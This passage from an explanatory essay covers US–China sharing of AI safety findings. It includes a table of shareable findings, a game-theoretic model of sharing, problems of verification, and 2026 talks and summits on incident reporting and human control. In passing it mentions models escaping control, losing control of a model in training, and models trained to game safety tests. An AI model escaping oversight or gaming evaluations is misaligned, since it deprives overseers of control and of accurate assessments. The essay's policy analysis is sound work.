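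| A better test of dangerous abilities | The rival may notice a danger it had missed | Somewhat, because developers can train models to do well on tests |
| A better method of controlling models | The rival's models become less likely to escape | Considerably, because models that follow instructions are more useful |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Little | Enormously |

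Incident notices and failed safety tests are the easiest to share, because a rival can learn about a danger from them without learning how to build anything. It is harder to judge whether to share methods of control. In Tan's model, if a disaster would mean a loss of 100 for each side, raising the rival's chance of safety from 70 to 80 per cent reduces the other side's expected loss by 10 if the rival wins. It also removes the saviour premium for a player whose own chance of safety is 80 per cent. But it makes the rival's AI more valuable. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed where attempts to restrict AI fail, since it would make whoever deploys superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it.

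Any rival would want to check what it was told. Katzke and Futerman describe a difficulty that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found in arms control generally. Inspection has to reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing other military secrets. Keeping the largest training centres separate from computers that run military AI could reduce this problem. Even so, a claim about one company's AI model may be impossible to check without access to the model, whereas German physicists could have checked a calculation about atmospheric ignition without seeing an American bomb.

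### Talks without a slowdown

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which match closely, except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. The announcement followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation. Amodei had urged the industry that month to "pace the frontier", with outside evaluators inside companies, coordination between developers and international cooperation, and Altman had agreed that the industry needed to slow down. Trump played down these calls.

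On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the talks to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This covers some of the findings that are easiest to share. He also cautioned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

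Governments can share through the channel only what they know. Lee and Hedlin point out that the voluntary safety accord American companies signed at the White House in September does not require them to report incidents to regulators. A federal task force is designing a reporting system but cannot enforce one. In 1942, the American government owned the ignition calculation but had no channel for sending it.

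Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency reported that Xi had urged both countries to make sure AI "remains under human control".

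On the same day, Trump ruled out anything that would slow development. He told other Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A new American rule that day further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*.

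None of this commits either country to stop or wait. An incident channel helps after something has gone wrong, if people survive to use it, and keeping weapons under human control does not prevent a company from losing control of a model in training. The talks could still matter if they gave each government some reason to think the other might hold back, since even a little trust can change the decision in both models. But Trump's speech gave China little reason to expect American restraint, and the chip rule was a reason to expect more competition. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, with their dispute over AI chips unresolved.
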